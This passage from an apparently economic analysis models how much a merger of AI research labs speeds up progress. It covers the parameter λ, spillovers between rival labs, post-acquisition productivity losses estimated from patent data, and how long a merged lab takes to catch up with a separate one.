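λ matters less than the long dispute about it might suggest. Without spillovers, moving λ from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the gain before losses from 1.55 to 2.16. When each lab absorbs half of its rivals' work, the merged lab has only 1.5 times as much effort to draw on as a separate lab, and the same change in λ raises the gain only from 1.18 to 1.33. Someone who wanted a better estimate would therefore learn more from finding out how many of one lab's recent improvements its rivals already use than from another attempt to measure λ.

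The loss also changes over time, which a single percentage doesn't show. In the first three years after an acquisition, inventors who stayed at the acquired drug company produced 30% fewer patents than similar inventors elsewhere, but in the next two years they produced only 4% fewer. If the merged lab's losses followed that pattern, with λ and s at 0.5 and ideas getting no harder to find, it would progress at 0.86 times the pace of a separate lab for three years and 1.18 times that pace afterwards. It would take almost five and a half years from the merger to catch up with a separate lab.

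If the first stage lasted only one year, the merged lab would catch up after about 22 months. If a government had merged the labs to win a two-year race, the merged lab would finish with about 2% more progress than one of the separate labs.
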